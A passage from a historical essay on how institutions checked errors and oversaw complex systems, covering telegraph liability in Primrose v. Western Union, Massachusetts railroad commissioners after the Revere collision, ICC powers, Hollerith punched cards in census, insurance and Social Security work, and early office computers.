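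In Morse code *a* is a dot and a dash, and *u* is two dots and a dash, so one extra dot caused the whole loss. The company's copies showed that the error arose between Brookville, a relay station in Kansas, and Ellis. One Brookville operator wrote the message down correctly and handed it to a colleague, who sent it to Ellis, where the operator wrote "buy". The colleague testified that he had sent the message word for word, and the Ellis operator testified that he had written down exactly what he received.

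Primrose had paid $1.15. The form he used said on the back that, for a message not repeated, the company would owe no more than the price of sending it, even if its own employees were negligent. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Primrose v. Western Union Tel. Co* (1894), the majority held that he could recover only that sum. Its reasoning ran roughly as follows:

- A telegraph company is not like a railroad carrying goods. It has to turn a message into other symbols, which makes errors likely, and it cannot see what the message is worth.
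- It may not escape liability for negligence altogether, but it may set a reasonable limit and charge more for a safer service.
- Primrose kept a supply of the forms in his office, and the terms bound him even though he did not remember reading them.
- At worst the operators had made an ordinary mistake, and nothing pointed to gross negligence.
- Under an English rule of 1854, damages for a broken contract cover only losses that both sides could have expected. Nobody at Western Union could have known that a string of code words concerned $20,000 worth of risk.

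Chief Justice Fuller and Justice Harlan dissented. The Supreme Court of Illinois had also disagreed with the majority's view in an earlier case, where an order to sell 100 shares arrived as 1,000. It held that the ordinary price already covered correct transmission, and that the company, which controlled the instruments and the operators, should have to show how the error happened. The majority in *Primrose* answered that the ordinary price covered only transmission at the sender's risk.

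Primrose could have caught the mistake by paying about 58 cents to have the message repeated, which the Court was sure would have exposed the difference between the two stations' copies. He and Toland could also have made the mistake less likely by choosing a code in which the word for "I have bought" did not look and sound so much like "buy". The operators had the least chance of noticing it, since both versions were nonsense to them.

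Toland could have seen that the message was corrupt. Its first word had also changed, from "despot" to "destroy", which in the code meant that Primrose had received Toland's message of the seventeenth, when it was only the sixteenth. The message told him to buy up to ten times as much as his first instructions had. But he had been waiting for an order to buy, and this looked like one. Asking Philadelphia to confirm it would have cost little compared with the price of the wool.

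The Court's rule makes some sense, because only the sender knows which messages matter enough to check. But the company accepted little responsibility even for repeated messages. It capped its liability for them at fifty times the sum paid, which for Primrose would have been less than $90, and elsewhere on the form it refused any liability for errors in code. It did sell insurance, at 2 percent for distances over 1,000 miles, so covering $20,000 would have cost about $400. Repeating the message would probably have saved Primrose from the loss, but if the error had survived, Western Union would still have paid him almost nothing. A railroad that skipped the repeat-back could wreck its own trains, whereas a telegraph company risked only the price of a telegram and so had little reason to make the check routine.

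In *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Coggin*, a federal appeals judge soon described the decision as settled law in the federal courts. The U.S. Supreme Court had relied partly on the customer's consent in 1894. In 1921 it went further and held that such a limit bound senders whether or not they knew of it or agreed to it, because it was part of a lawfully established rate.

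## Public commissions learn to inspect the railroads, 1869–1920

The Erie's hourly reports went to the company's own general superintendent. Outsiders saw little of how a railroad made its decisions, and they usually learned what they did after a wreck or in a lawsuit. In 1869 Massachusetts appointed commissioners who could question railroad officers, read company accounts and publish what they learned. Congress created a federal commission in 1887.

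### The Revere collision

On August 26, 1871, an express on the Eastern Railroad ran into the back of a local train standing at Revere, near Boston. Adams, who investigated the collision as a Massachusetts commissioner, counted 29 dead and 57 injured. Other counts run as high as 32 dead (Blanchard, 2023, *1871 — Aug 26, Trains Collide, Eastern RR of Mass., Revere Station*).

The Eastern was running 192 trains a day that week instead of the scheduled 152, and its managers directed none of them by telegraph. The accident developed over about two hours:

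1. A locomotive broke down at Lynn, so a train due in from a single-track branch ran an hour and a half late.
2. The rules forbade outbound trains to enter the branch until that train had come off it. The first outbound branch train therefore stopped at the junction in Everett, blocking the main track.
3. The man who worked the switches there usually broke the rule and moved such a train out of the way. He was sick that day, and his substitute followed the rule.
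4. The local train, a second branch train and the Portland express lined up behind.
5. When the late train finally cleared the junction, the local went ahead on the main line. The express engineer saw only the second branch train turn off in front of him and concluded that the track was clear.
6. The local's conductor assumed that the express crew knew he was ahead. He never looked at his watch, which would have told him that he was running on the express's time.

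At Revere, the engineer of the express was looking up for a signal on a mast and noticed the local train's dim lanterns too late for the hand brakes to stop the express.

At the hearings, the commissioners asked crews how the Eastern ran its trains on other days. American Heritage's *The Great Rail Wreck At Revere* retells some of the answers. The superintendent, Jeremiah Prescott, announced extra trains by telling a departing conductor to inform another conductor he would meet on the way. Once, a freight train waited some eight hours at Salem for an extra passenger train that was waiting overnight at Ipswich for the freight. A conductor testified that he had often complained about the hand brakes and that Prescott told him to do the best he could. Officers from other lines then explained that their lines already used air brakes, and that the Old Colony had begun using the telegraph in 1857.

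The conductor's complaint had gone no further than the man responsible for the problem. The hearing let him tell the commissioners, who could use the other companies' evidence to judge whether Prescott's methods were normal. The board was already two years old when the trains collided, but its annual inspections covered track, bridges, stations and shops. They could reveal a rotten bridge but not how Prescott announced trains, which the commissioners could learn only by asking the people who ran them.

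The Eastern Railroad was liable for negligence, but an investigation found that it "had broken no existing law" (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, citing the historian Thomas McCraw). The collision cost the company about half a million dollars in damages, and a new general manager introduced telegraph dispatching. The injured and the bereaved could make the company pay, but no law had required it to use the telegraph, air brakes or brighter lamps before the collision.

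### A board that could only recommend

The 1869 law gave the three commissioners wide access to information and almost no power to give orders. Crafts, in *State Railroad Commissions*, published by the trade paper *Railroad Gazette* in 1883, describes its main provisions:

- Railroads had to give the board information on request, with copies of their leases and contracts.
- The board had to investigate every accident that killed somebody.
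- If a company broke the law and ignored a written warning, the board reported it to the Attorney General.
- On fares, repairs, stations and ways of running trains, the board could tell a company what it ought to do and report the matter to the legislature.
- Nobody who worked for a Massachusetts railroad or held its stock could serve on the board.

Adams reputedly wrote the bill. According to McCraw's chapter *Adams and the Sunshine Commission*, he set out in 1867 to teach himself the railroad business, publish what he learned and use the resulting reputation to win a public post. His first colleagues on the board were a merchant and an engineer. He called it "a species of lens" for concentrating scattered public opinion on one company.

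The commissioners could not give orders, so they had to persuade, and they published their reasons on each complaint. Crafts says that companies responded to nearly every recommendation by following it or by making some other arrangement that satisfied the people complaining. A manager who rejected a well-argued recommendation also risked provoking a statute, because nobody in Massachusetts disputed the legislature's right to regulate railroads.

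After Revere, the board worked out a new code of operating rules with the managers of several leading railroads and urged all the companies to adopt better equipment. At the time of the collision, only one railroad in the state, the Boston & Providence, made real use of air brakes. By the autumn of 1874, they were on 313 locomotives and 997 cars. By 1878, the Miller platform, a stronger car end and coupling that made it harder for one car to plow into the next, was on 1,685 of the state's 1,792 cars.

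Adams reports that Massachusetts railroads carried at least 230 million passengers between the Revere accident and the Wollaston accident of 1878, and that only two died from causes beyond their own control. He gave most of the credit to the lessons of Revere. But he was judging changes he had campaigned for, and the period ends just before nineteen people died at Wollaston. Managers had also watched the Eastern pay half a million dollars, which may have persuaded them as much as any report did. We can't separate the two influences without figures from similar states that had no such board.

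Publicity worked less well on fares and freight rates. Some companies cut them when the commissioners asked, but others replied that their rates covered only operating expenses and fair dividends. In frustration, the commissioners proposed that the state buy the Fitchburg Railroad and run it as a competitor to force the other companies' prices down. The legislature refused, and the commissioners later dropped the idea. They still had to find out whether the companies were telling the truth about their expenses.

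### One meaning for each heading

At first the commissioners could not judge the companies from their returns. Crafts says the companies kept their books so differently that comparing the returns was "simply absurd". The main problem was that each company decided for itself whether to count a permanent improvement as an operating expense.

Suppose two railroads have the same income, spend the same amount on running trains and each build the same bridge:

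| | Railroad A | Railroad B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Running trains and making repairs | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| New bridge | $100,000, entered as an operating expense | $100,000, entered as construction |
| Reported operating expenses | $700,000 | $600,000 |
| Reported surplus | $300,000 | $400,000 |

Railroad A can tell the commissioners that it has less room to cut fares, and Railroad B can tell investors that it is better managed. Both returns are honest, but a reader who compares them will reach a false conclusion.

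In 1876 the Massachusetts legislature let the board prescribe one system of accounts for every railroad in the state. The board appointed a supervisor of accounts, who worked out the system with the companies' auditors. It left the details of bookkeeping to each company and required only that they all enter operating expenses and improvements under the same general headings. Commissioners in other states adopted much the same system.

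Readers of the accounts could now see that one railroad spent more on repairs than its neighbor, but not why, because the accounts did not show whether a repair was necessary or a bridge was safe. A company that put off repairs would report lower expenses than a careful one and look better managed until something broke.

### A federal commission without power over rates

A state board's authority ended at the state border. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Wabash* case that a state could not regulate rates on traffic that crossed into another state. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later joined the Court, described the consequences in *The New Haven*. The New Haven railroad claimed rights under the laws of seven states, and he thought Massachusetts had no effective legal control over it except in strictly local matters.

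Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887, with five commissioners on fixed terms. The ICC could examine books, compel testimony and require reports from railroads across the country. The law said that rates must be "reasonable and just", and the ICC could set aside a rate that was not. The commissioners took this to mean they could also set a new one.

In 1897, the Supreme Court ruled in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company* that the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) could not set future railroad rates. The Court said that setting them was a legislative power and that Congress had not granted it to the ICC. It added that so large a power "is never to be implied", especially since legislatures knew the usual words for granting it. The ICC also could not get the same result indirectly by finding a past rate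 unreasonable and asking a court to enforce a lower one in future.

If the commissioners found that a railroad was charging 60 cents for a haul that should cost 50, they could condemn the 60-cent rate, but the railroad could then charge 59 and wait for another complaint. Justice Harlan, in one of his dissents that year, said the Court had left the ICC without authority "to do anything of an effective character". The ICC won only one appeal to the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906, according to the encyclopedia entry *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*.

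The Massachusetts board had no power to set rates either, but companies there expected the legislature to act if they ignored the board. Congress took nine years to respond to the Court. The Hepburn Act of 1906 and the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 expressly gave the ICC power over rates, so commissioners who found a charge unreasonable could replace it as well as report it.

### Steamboats and merry-go-rounds, 1912

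The 1906 act also let the ICC prescribe how companies kept their books and have its inspectors examine them. Companies could not lawfully keep any other books, which would have let them show the government one version of their business and manage by another.

Some steamship companies on the Great Lakes objected. The ICC clearly regulated the traffic they shared with railroads, but that traffic brought in less than 20 percent of the Goodrich Transit Company's revenue and less than 1 percent of the White Star Line's. The ICC also wanted the accounts of two amusement parks that White Star ran in Michigan. A lower court held that the ICC could demand accounts only for the shared traffic.

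In 1912 the Supreme Court reversed that decision. The justices reasoned that if the ICC could see only some of the accounts, a company could hide forbidden favors to particular shippers in the rest. They also doubted that anyone could separate the accounts, because one ship carried every kind of traffic with one crew and one general bill of expenses. They answered the objection that the ICC was regulating business outside its authority by stating that "the requiring of information concerning a business is not regulation of that business".

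The legal distinction between inspecting a business and regulating it made sense, since the ICC could read the merry-go-round accounts without setting the price of a ride. In practice the difference was smaller. Massachusetts had changed how railroads behaved largely by demanding information and publishing it, and the steamship companies feared that publishing their affairs would harm them.

The argument about the ship also exposed a limit of uniform accounts. Unless the crew's wages could be divided between local passengers and through freight, the accounts could not show what it cost to carry one shipper's barrel of flour. They could still show whether the company was making money and how its total costs compared with those of similar lines. But a shipper who thought a rate unfair wanted to know the cost of carrying his own barrel, which had to be estimated.

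### Accident reports

In 1910 Congress also authorized the ICC to investigate serious railroad accidents and publish its conclusions, and barred the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. This partly separated the search for causes from disputes over liability, though an employee could still lose his job over what he admitted.

How much an accident report revealed depended on what its writers were looking for. The Maine Board of Railroad Commissioners wrote in 1874 that every so-called accident came from "a fault or a crime", and thought a capable investigator could nearly always trace it to an accountable person. By that standard, the Revere collision was easy to explain, because the local train's conductor had not looked at his watch. Adams agreed that this was the immediate cause, but he also asked why the company had no telegraph dispatching, why the tail lamps were so dim, and why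 a junction worked only when somebody broke the rules. Those questions led to the managers, who could change such things.

Reports in a common form also let outsiders compare companies or countries, provided that everyone counted the same events. Adams's figures for rear-end collisions could easily mislead because the British count included only collisions that officials thought important enough for a special inquiry, while the American count included every reported case. British inspectors reported on 86 in the nine years from 1870 to 1878, while America had 138 in 1878 alone. Yet Adams believed that these collisions were less frequent in America, where the lines were less crowded.

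Like the Erie's reports, even a complete count left out dangers that had not yet hurt anyone. The junction at Everett was one such danger, even while the regular man was there to clear the track.

### Who could check the commissioners

Once the ICC could set rates, it too became a distant decision-maker. A railroad or shipper that thought the commission had made a mistake could ask a court to intervene, and judges had to decide how closely to review its decisions.

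Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, thinks this began a pattern that continues today, which he calls the "capability-accountability trap". To govern a complicated technology, a government has to hire experts. But as it becomes more expert, judges, legislators and voters find it harder to follow its decisions and tell whether it is acting in the public interest. Weber had a similar worry about officials who knew more than their masters. In Caputo's account, courts responded by reviewing procedure instead of substance.

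He bases this on several Supreme Court decisions between 1910 and 1913. Suppose the ICC ordered a railroad to cut its rate on coal from 90 cents a ton to 80. Under those decisions, a judge would ask whether Congress had given the ICC this power, whether the railroad had received a proper hearing, and whether the written record contained enough evidence. The judge would not ask whether 80 cents was the best rate, unless the order was so arbitrary as to be invalid, so a bad rate could survive review if the ICC had followed every required step.

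The written record made the ICC easier to oversee. A railroad could see the evidence against it and answer it, and a judge could later check how the commissioners reached their decision. The railroads' consecutively numbered train orders had served a similar purpose. But as Caputo says, courts could make an agency give reasons without ensuring that the reasons were good. Legislators met too rarely to correct individual rates, and voters could not remove the commissioners.

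Caputo's history emphasizes technology because, he says, legal scholars have studied its role less. He aims to identify a pattern without fully explaining it. In a footnote citing Elizabeth Sanders's *Roots of Reform*, he acknowledges that the ICC also came out of decades of farmers' organizing, the Granger laws that farmers won in several states, and fights within the political parties over federal regulation.

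Others doubt that farmers were behind the state commissions. *The Progressive Era*, by the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, argues that local merchants did much of the campaigning, and that the railroads welcomed the commissions and tried to use them to limit competition. Adams did become president of a large railroad, the Union Pacific, in 1884. Crafts confirms that the Boston Board of Trade, manufacturers and some railroad investors supported the 1869 Massachusetts bill. But he also says that the railroads generally distrusted the bill rather than welcomed it, and that their shrewder managers accepted it because they feared a harsher law.

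The political explanations account better for when the commissions appeared and what they could do. By 1855, long before any of these laws, the Erie was too complicated for its directors to follow. Massachusetts created its board two years before the Revere collision, when merchants and manufacturers were asking for lower rates. The 1897 decision depended on the powers Congress had granted the ICC, so better experts there would not have changed it.

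Caputo's explanation is more useful for the years after 1906, when judges had to review rates set by the ICC, a specialist body. Even then, judges may have deferred because Congress had given the decision to the ICC, whether or not they could follow the evidence. If they deferred because the evidence was hard to follow, they should have deferred more readily in complicated cases than in simple ones. Caputo's few cases from 1910 to 1913 are not enough to test that.

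## Punched cards in census, insurance and Social Security offices, 1890–1950

Uniform accounts reduced each railroad to a few pages of figures, which a small staff could compare by hand. The census, by contrast, recorded more than twenty facts about every person in the United States. In 1880 clerks counted the answers by making tally marks in small squares and adding them up, and they left much of the information uncounted. Herman Hollerith, an engineer who had worked on that census, complained in *An Electric Tabulating System* (1889) that nobody could say how many Americans were married, although the enumerators had asked everyone.

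Hollerith proposed punching each person's answers as holes in a card and counting the holes with an electrical machine. In 1888 he competed against two rivals to process census returns from part of St. Louis. According to the Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine*, he transferred the answers to cards in 72.5 hours, while the others took 100.5 and 144.5 hours to record theirs. He then prepared the data for counting in 5.5 hours, against 44.5 and 55.5. Historians' estimates of how much time his machines saved on the actual census range from a month and a half to three years, according to WETA's *The First Electric Census, Brought to You by the Hollerith Tabulator* (2024).

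More than nine-tenths of Hollerith's time in the contest went into copying answers onto cards by hand, the step his machine could check least.

### Six cards for one household

Imagine a family of six in Cincinnati in June 1890. The father, Karl, is a carpenter of 43 who was born in Germany and has not become an American citizen. The enumerator writes the family's answers on a schedule and sends it to Washington by registered mail. There the household goes through these steps:

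1. An operator sees six names and presses a key marked 6. One dial adds a family of six, and another adds six people. Scientific American's *The Census Of The United States* reported that operators counted the whole country twice this way.
2. A clerk stamps a number on each of six blank cards to match the six lines on the schedule. A machine then punches the code for the family's district through all six at once.
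3. Another clerk moves a pointer over a template and presses it into the hole for each answer. Each press punches the matching place on the card. A clerk could finish about 500 cards a day.
4. An operator lays Karl's card in a press and pulls down the handle. Where the card has a hole, a spring-loaded pin passes through into a small cup of mercury and completes an electrical circuit, which moves a dial forward by one. Elsewhere the card pushes the pin back.
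5. The same circuits can open one lid on a box with about two dozen compartments. The operator drops the card in and closes the lid, so that the cards are sorted for the next count.

Relays, switches worked by an electric current, let the machine count combinations of traits. A dial for foreign-born white men moved only if Karl's card had holes for all three traits. A clerk copied each dial's total by hand at the end of the day and reset the dial to zero, according to Columbia University Computing History's *Hollerith 1890 Census Tabulator and the evolution of the IBM punch card*.

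Sorting by occupation put Karl's card with the other carpenters' cards and his wife's card elsewhere. Only the number stamped on each card linked it to their household.

### What the press rejected

In *The Electrical Tabulating Machine* (1894), Hollerith explained that he had wired the machine to require an answer about citizenship for foreign-born men over 21 and for nobody else. If a clerk forgot to punch the answer, the machine would not count the card, and somebody then looked up the missing answer on the census schedule. The operator could also set the machine to count only the blacksmiths of New York, so that a stray card for a carpenter or a Bostonian would not register.

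If the clerk punched "citizen" for Karl by mistake, the card passed the machine's check. Hollerith admitted that the machine could not detect an error that was consistent with the rest of the card. It also could not correct the card if Karl had lied to the enumerator or misunderstood him. When the Royal Statistical Society discussed Hollerith's paper, William Ogle described a new question on the 1891 English census that asked whether a person was an employer, an employee or neither. Many people put a cross in all three columns, and in some trades the returns showed more employers than employees.

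Offices dealt with bad punching by having somebody redo part of the work. Noel Humphreys of the English census told the same meeting that his office redid at least a tenth. Hollerith had told him that the Americans did this at first, but cut it back once the operators, nearly all of them women, became expert. American officials thus reduced the human check on the one operation that the machine could not fully check.

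A census could tolerate some punching errors. One mispunched card changed a national total by one, whereas a single slip on a tally sheet could misplace hundreds of people. With so many cards, such errors mattered even less, as long as clerks didn't all make the same mistake. Nobody can now measure how often they made mistakes, because the government later destroyed the 1890 forms and cards.

Operators could control the pace of work by disabling their machines. According to the Computer History Museum, mechanics who came to fix a machine often found that somebody had emptied a mercury cup into a spittoon to get a rest.

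### Railroads and insurers

Businesses needed to add amounts of money as well as count cards. In the 1890s Hollerith worked with the New York Central Railroad to build a tabulator that could do this, and the railroad used his machines on nearly four million waybills a year, the papers that accompany freight. *A long engagement* (Gwynne, 2021) describes how the Lancashire and Yorkshire Railway in Britain punched cards from the 3,000 or so returns its engine drivers handed in each day. By 1913 the railway's managers knew that an average locomotive earned £1,825 on passenger work and £2,290 on freight. McCallum's clerks had worked out unit costs by hand from similar returns in the 1850s, but cards made it easy to re-sort the returns under different headings.

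Yates (1993) traced the use of punched-card machines in American life insurance in *Co-evolution of Information Processing Technology and Use*, which led to her book *Structuring the Information Age*. Prudential installed Hollerith's equipment in 1891 but found that it sorted cards too slowly. The company's actuary, John Gore, invented a sorter that handled 250 cards a minute, and his brother-in-law built it.

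Insurers needed more accuracy than the census did. An error of one person in a national total is harmless, but an error on one policy can cost a widow her money, and a policy might stay in force for fifty years. In 1909 New York Life therefore had two clerks independently punch a card for every policy, on stock of different colors. Someone then compared the two cards by laying one over the other and holding them up to the light. If each clerk spoiled one card in a hundred, both would spoil the same card only about once in ten thousand, and they would seldom make the same mistake on it. But both clerks copied from the same papers, so an error in the original would appear on both cards, just as a train crew would repeat back a dispatcher's wrong order. In 1917 Hollerith's successors brought out a verifier, which let a second operator check a card without punching another.

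Copying the machine's totals also caused mistakes. Early tabulators could not print, so operators wrote down what the dials showed. Printing tabulators removed that step in the 1910s, but on some models an operator had to insert a special card wherever a subtotal belonged. If a card was missing, the machine printed a wrong total that looked like a correct one.

The cards also limited what an office could know about a customer. A card had 45 columns, and a name took 15 to 18 of them, so insurers generally kept names and addresses on separate metal plates or stencils. Staff had to make the plates match the cards whenever a customer moved or changed a policy. In 1938, only 2 of 95 companies in an industry survey used tabulators to print the customer's details on premium notices.

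Metropolitan Life tried to avoid such compromises. One of its actuaries argued that the company was big enough to demand machines that fitted its system, and by 1926 it had paid the inventor J. Royden Peirce more than $1 million for them. He never delivered a complete installation. By 1940 the company had some 300 pieces of standard IBM equipment, which gave it flexibility but required it to accept a form of record that other people had designed.

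### What clerks could still correct

New York Life expected its new cards to pay for themselves in three to five years through savings on clerks' wages. The cards also divided the clerks' work. Humphreys had pointed out that the English census gave occupations to one group of experts and birthplaces to another, while an American operator punched everything on the card. To make this safe, he thought an expert should first mark the difficult answers with a code, so that punching became purely mechanical. The expert then decided whether "works at the mill" meant a weaver or a watchman, and the punch operator had no reason to think about it.

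Some companies tried to keep their records readable. Phoenix Mutual printed labels over the columns and left room for handwriting, so a clerk could still take out one card and see a policy's status.

Yates's evidence mainly covers machines and the managers who chose them, with much less on the clerks. But a remark from 1952 shows that after four decades of tabulating machines, insurers still depended on clerks to notice when a record made no sense. At a meeting of the Society of Actuaries, a speaker describing a plan for electronic computers warned that with computers, insurers could no longer count on the "good sense and judgment" of the clerks who corrected "errors and absurdities". He proposed keeping three separate files and checking them against each other once a year.

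### Twenty-six million accounts

The Social Security Act of 1935 gave American workers pensions based on their lifetime wages. The government therefore had to keep an account for each worker and credit it whenever any employer reported paying that person. Post offices began registering workers late in 1936, and within months more than 26 million had applied.

A typist at a post office center copied each application onto a form that already bore an account number. In Baltimore, two clerks separately coded the application and the typed form. A third clerk punched a master card from the typed form, and someone checked the card against the coded application. An error by one clerk would usually cause a mismatch.

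The government also expected misspellings, so it indexed names by a code that ignored vowels and grouped similar consonants. "Smith" and "Smyth" had the same number and were filed together. Fay and Wasserman (1938) claimed in *Accounting Operations of the Bureau of Old-Age Insurance* that a practiced clerk could find any of nearly 40 million names in under a minute.

They also described how a wage report reached a worker's account. In outline:

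1. The employer sent the report to the local tax collector, who forwarded it to Baltimore in blocks of about 1,000 workers.
2. Clerks punched an earnings card for each worker with the account number, surname and wages. A machine checked that the number of cards and the total wages matched the employer's report.
3. Machines sorted the cards by account number. A collator, which compares two sets of cards, set each one beside the master card with the same number.
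4. If the names disagreed, clerks took the card out and searched the files.
5. An accounting machine added the remaining wages to the workers' ledger sheets. The sum it posted had to equal the total from the earlier steps.

Balanced totals showed that no wages had gone missing between the employer's report and the ledgers, but the totals would still have balanced if a machine had credited Miller's wages to Jones. Comparing names caught that kind of error, but it probably would not have caught a wrong number that belonged to another worker with the same surname, because the earnings card carried only a surname.

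### Wages that belonged to nobody

The procedure depended on the employer writing down each worker's account number. *Wage Reports Must Be Right* (Broughton, 1940) describes a warehouse that reported a trucker as "George—$54" and another employer that reported "20 employees—$200". Another reported a worker called Dummy and, when the government asked, explained that the man was deaf and could not speak.

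Of 73.9 million wage items for 1937, 7.4 million arrived without an account number, and some of those also lacked a name. For 1938 the figure was 4.1 million out of 114.7 million. Some employers had kept no records early in 1937 because they expected the Supreme Court to strike down the Social Security Act. By the time the Court upheld it in May, many workers had left and could not be traced.

Fay and Wasserman gave a very different impression in June 1938, when they wrote that fewer than 0.02 of 1 percent of wage cards would require a letter to an employer. Yet their section had begun setting aside the cards without numbers in October 1937 and knew by December how many there were. The low figure may refer only to cards that had a number and reached the comparison with the master file. If so, it was accurate for that stage but badly misleading about the work as a whole.

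The two agencies also needed different information. The tax collectors dealt with employers, but could balance their books without account numbers. The Social Security Board needed the numbers, though the law gave it no say over when and how employers paid. The Board could subpoena records, but chose to begin by explaining the rules to employers.

At the end of 1937 the Board authorized extra staff to identify the incomplete items. In November 1938 it estimated that checks in Baltimore could settle about 60 percent of them. From March 1939 field offices took lists of the rest to employers, starting with items over $100. Between August and November 1939, before the first monthly pensions fell due, staff identified 3.5 million items worth $456.1 million. The incomplete share of new reports also fell, from 11.7 percent in July 1937 to 1.1 percent in March 1940.

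Broughton worked for the Board's information service and wrote partly to answer newspaper attacks. He argued that the lost items had little effect on pensions. More than a quarter were for less than $10, and in over 90 percent of the cases that officials sampled, restoring the credit raised the future pension by between half a cent and 40 cents a month. But these figures don't show how the losses were distributed among workers. A laborer who took ten short jobs a year might lose credit for all ten, and Broughton himself wrote that most incomplete reports came from a few industries, some of them with high turnover.

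Workers could check their own accounts by asking for a statement. About 400,000 did so in three years, less than 1 percent of those with wages on record. Broughton took the low number as a sign of confidence, though many workers may have given no thought to a pension decades away. He adds that more than 92 percent of the statements were correct. People who suspected an error were probably more likely to ask, so that rate can't be applied to all accounts. Still, these requests were by far the best outside check on the agency's records.

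In the fall of 1939, reporters claimed that the Board had neglected the problem and put pensions at risk. A House subcommittee then questioned officials, and its ranking minority member toured the Baltimore office. The subcommittee blamed careless employers and praised the Board. It was probably right about the cause, but the affected workers still bore the loss unless somebody found their records.

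In October 2005, the file of unmatched wages still held about 255 million items worth $520 billion, from every year since 1937, according to the Social Security Administration (2006). The agency's equipment and procedures changed little between 1936 and 1955. The backlog of the 1930s concerned pensions that nobody could yet claim, but the agency's failure with Supplemental Security Income in 1974 affected people who needed the money that month.

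### The 1942 removal of Japanese Americans

Workers could ask to see their wage accounts, but the people counted in a census table had no equivalent and seldom learned how officials used the table.

Hollerith noted that the first run of the 1890 cards counted Japanese residents separately in each of more than 40,000 enumeration districts. The 1940 census also recorded race, and within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Census Bureau staff were using its cards to make tables of the Japanese American population. Early in 1942 they gave the army counts for small areas, in some cities down to the block, and the Bureau sent a statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help.

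The tables held no names, but the army didn't need them. Once officers knew how many people of Japanese ancestry lived in each neighborhood, they could divide the West Coast into areas with about a thousand of them each, arrange transport and places in the camps, and post notices ordering them to report. The army removed more than 110,000 people, most of them American citizens.

The army's final report acknowledged the census cards, so the Bureau's help was not a complete secret. But for decades officials cited the Bureau's wartime conduct as proof that it protected confidentiality, because it had not given names to the army. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer challenged this in *After Pearl Harbor* (2000), which used government records to show how readily the Bureau's leaders had offered to help. The Bureau's director, Kenneth Prewitt, apologized that year.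 In 2007 Anderson and Seltzer reported that the Bureau had also given the Treasury Department the names and addresses of Japanese Americans around Washington, D.C., in 1943. A wartime law had suspended the ban on such disclosures.

The government would probably have removed people even without the tables, since the president and the army had ordered it and local officials could have found most families. The tables made the removal faster and harder to escape. Confidentiality law gave little protection because it covered each person's answers, while the army was removing a whole group and needed only to know where its members lived. Nobody outside the government could object to the tables in 1942, and no one ever held the officials who supplied them accountable.

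Officials created Social Security numbers only to track earnings, but agencies and businesses came to use them as a nearly universal identifier (Puckett, *The Story of the Social Security Number*).

### What managers learned from the figures

Thomas Johnson and Robert Kaplan argued in *Relevance Lost* (1987) that American managers had come to rely on figures that no longer described their factories. In their account, nineteenth-century mills, railroads and steelworks measured costs to run the work better. Companies had developed nearly all the methods of modern management accounting by 1925, but development then stopped. Accountants increasingly prepared figures for investors and auditors, who wanted consistent totals, and managers used the same figures because a second set of books was expensive. By the 1980s, they wrote, the information reached managers "too late, too aggregated, and too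 distorted" to guide decisions.

Overhead, the cost of things such as supervision and machine maintenance, shows how this could happen. Take a factory with $100,000 of overhead, most of it spent on resetting machines between batches. It makes two parts:

| | Standard part | Special part |
|---|---|---|
| Units made | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours of labor | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Machine resettings | 10 | 10 |
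| Overhead per unit, shared by labor hours | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Overhead per unit, shared by resettings | $5.56 | $50.00 |

If the special part sells for $30 more than its wages and materials, the first method shows a $20 profit on each one and the second a $20 loss. An auditor can accept either method, because both add up to $100,000. But a manager who sees only the first will try to sell more special parts, even though a foreman would know that those parts keep stopping the machines.

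Critics doubted that the figures had ever served mainly to inform. Mahmoud Ezzamel, Keith Hoskin and Richard Macve replied in 1990 that accounting had been a means of disciplining people from the start. Trevor Hopper and Peter Armstrong argued in 1991 that employers had developed cost accounting largely to get more work out of labor. The Erie Railroad partly supports them. McCallum wanted his reports to identify delinquents, and his comparisons between divisions ignored the hills, so misleading figures existed before the 1920s. But the critics' point doesn't refute the arithmetic in the table, because a factory can use its accounts to press workers harder and also lose money by misjudging which part to make.

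Johnson and Kaplan later drew different lessons from their book. Kaplan worked on better measures, including costing methods that assign overhead to the activities that cause it. Johnson argued in *Relevance Regained* (1992) that better cost figures would not be enough, because the mistake was using accounts to control operations from a distance. He wanted managers to study the work itself and to give the people doing it the information and authority to improve it.

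## Office computers and what managers knew of them, 1950s–1980s

In November 1958 the *Harvard Business Review* published *Management in the 1980s*, a forecast by two business professors, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler. Large American companies were then hiring many middle managers and leaving more decisions to them. Leavitt and Whisler expected computers to reverse this. Middle managers spent much of their time collecting figures, making plans from them and passing both along, and a computer running mathematical methods for scheduling or stock control could do much of that work. They expected planning to move up to top executives and a small group of specialists, much as industrial engineers had earlier taken planning away from factory workers. Many of the remaining middle managers would have more routine jobs, with lower pay and standing.

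This prediction relied on analogy, since few companies yet used computers for anything but clerical work. Myers, in *The Impact of Computers on Management*, lists it among predictions that projected the rapid progress of the 1950s into the 1980s.

### Who gained authority

Whisler tested the forecast himself in *The Impact of Computers on Organizations* (1970), a study of about twenty life insurers. Insurers had used punched cards for decades and were among the first businesses to buy computers. The companies reported that without computers they would have needed many more clerks but hardly any more managers. They said computers had also led them to merge some departments and remove some layers of hierarchy, and that decisions had tended to move upward.

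This evidence supports the forecast about centralization better than the one about middle managers' jobs. But the companies could only estimate what would have happened without computers, and an insurer whose executives already wanted tighter control may have bought a computer partly for that reason.

In *Computers and Politics* (1982), James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling and Kenneth Kraemer concluded that computing in American local governments, where several groups competed for power, mostly strengthened whoever was already in charge. They called this pattern reinforcement politics. They used 1970s surveys of several hundred city and county governments, and researchers visited 42 cities to interview officials and see how they used computers. The evidence fitted this pattern better than the possibilities that computing gave power to technical experts, helped managers run the whole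 government more rationally, or spread influence among many groups.

This could happen without anyone plotting it, because whoever controlled the budget decided which records went onto the computer first and which reports it would produce. If a city manager commissioned a budget system, the manager's staff could compare departments in new ways, while council members still saw the summary the staff sent them. In a city with a strong mayor, the same equipment would more likely help the mayor.

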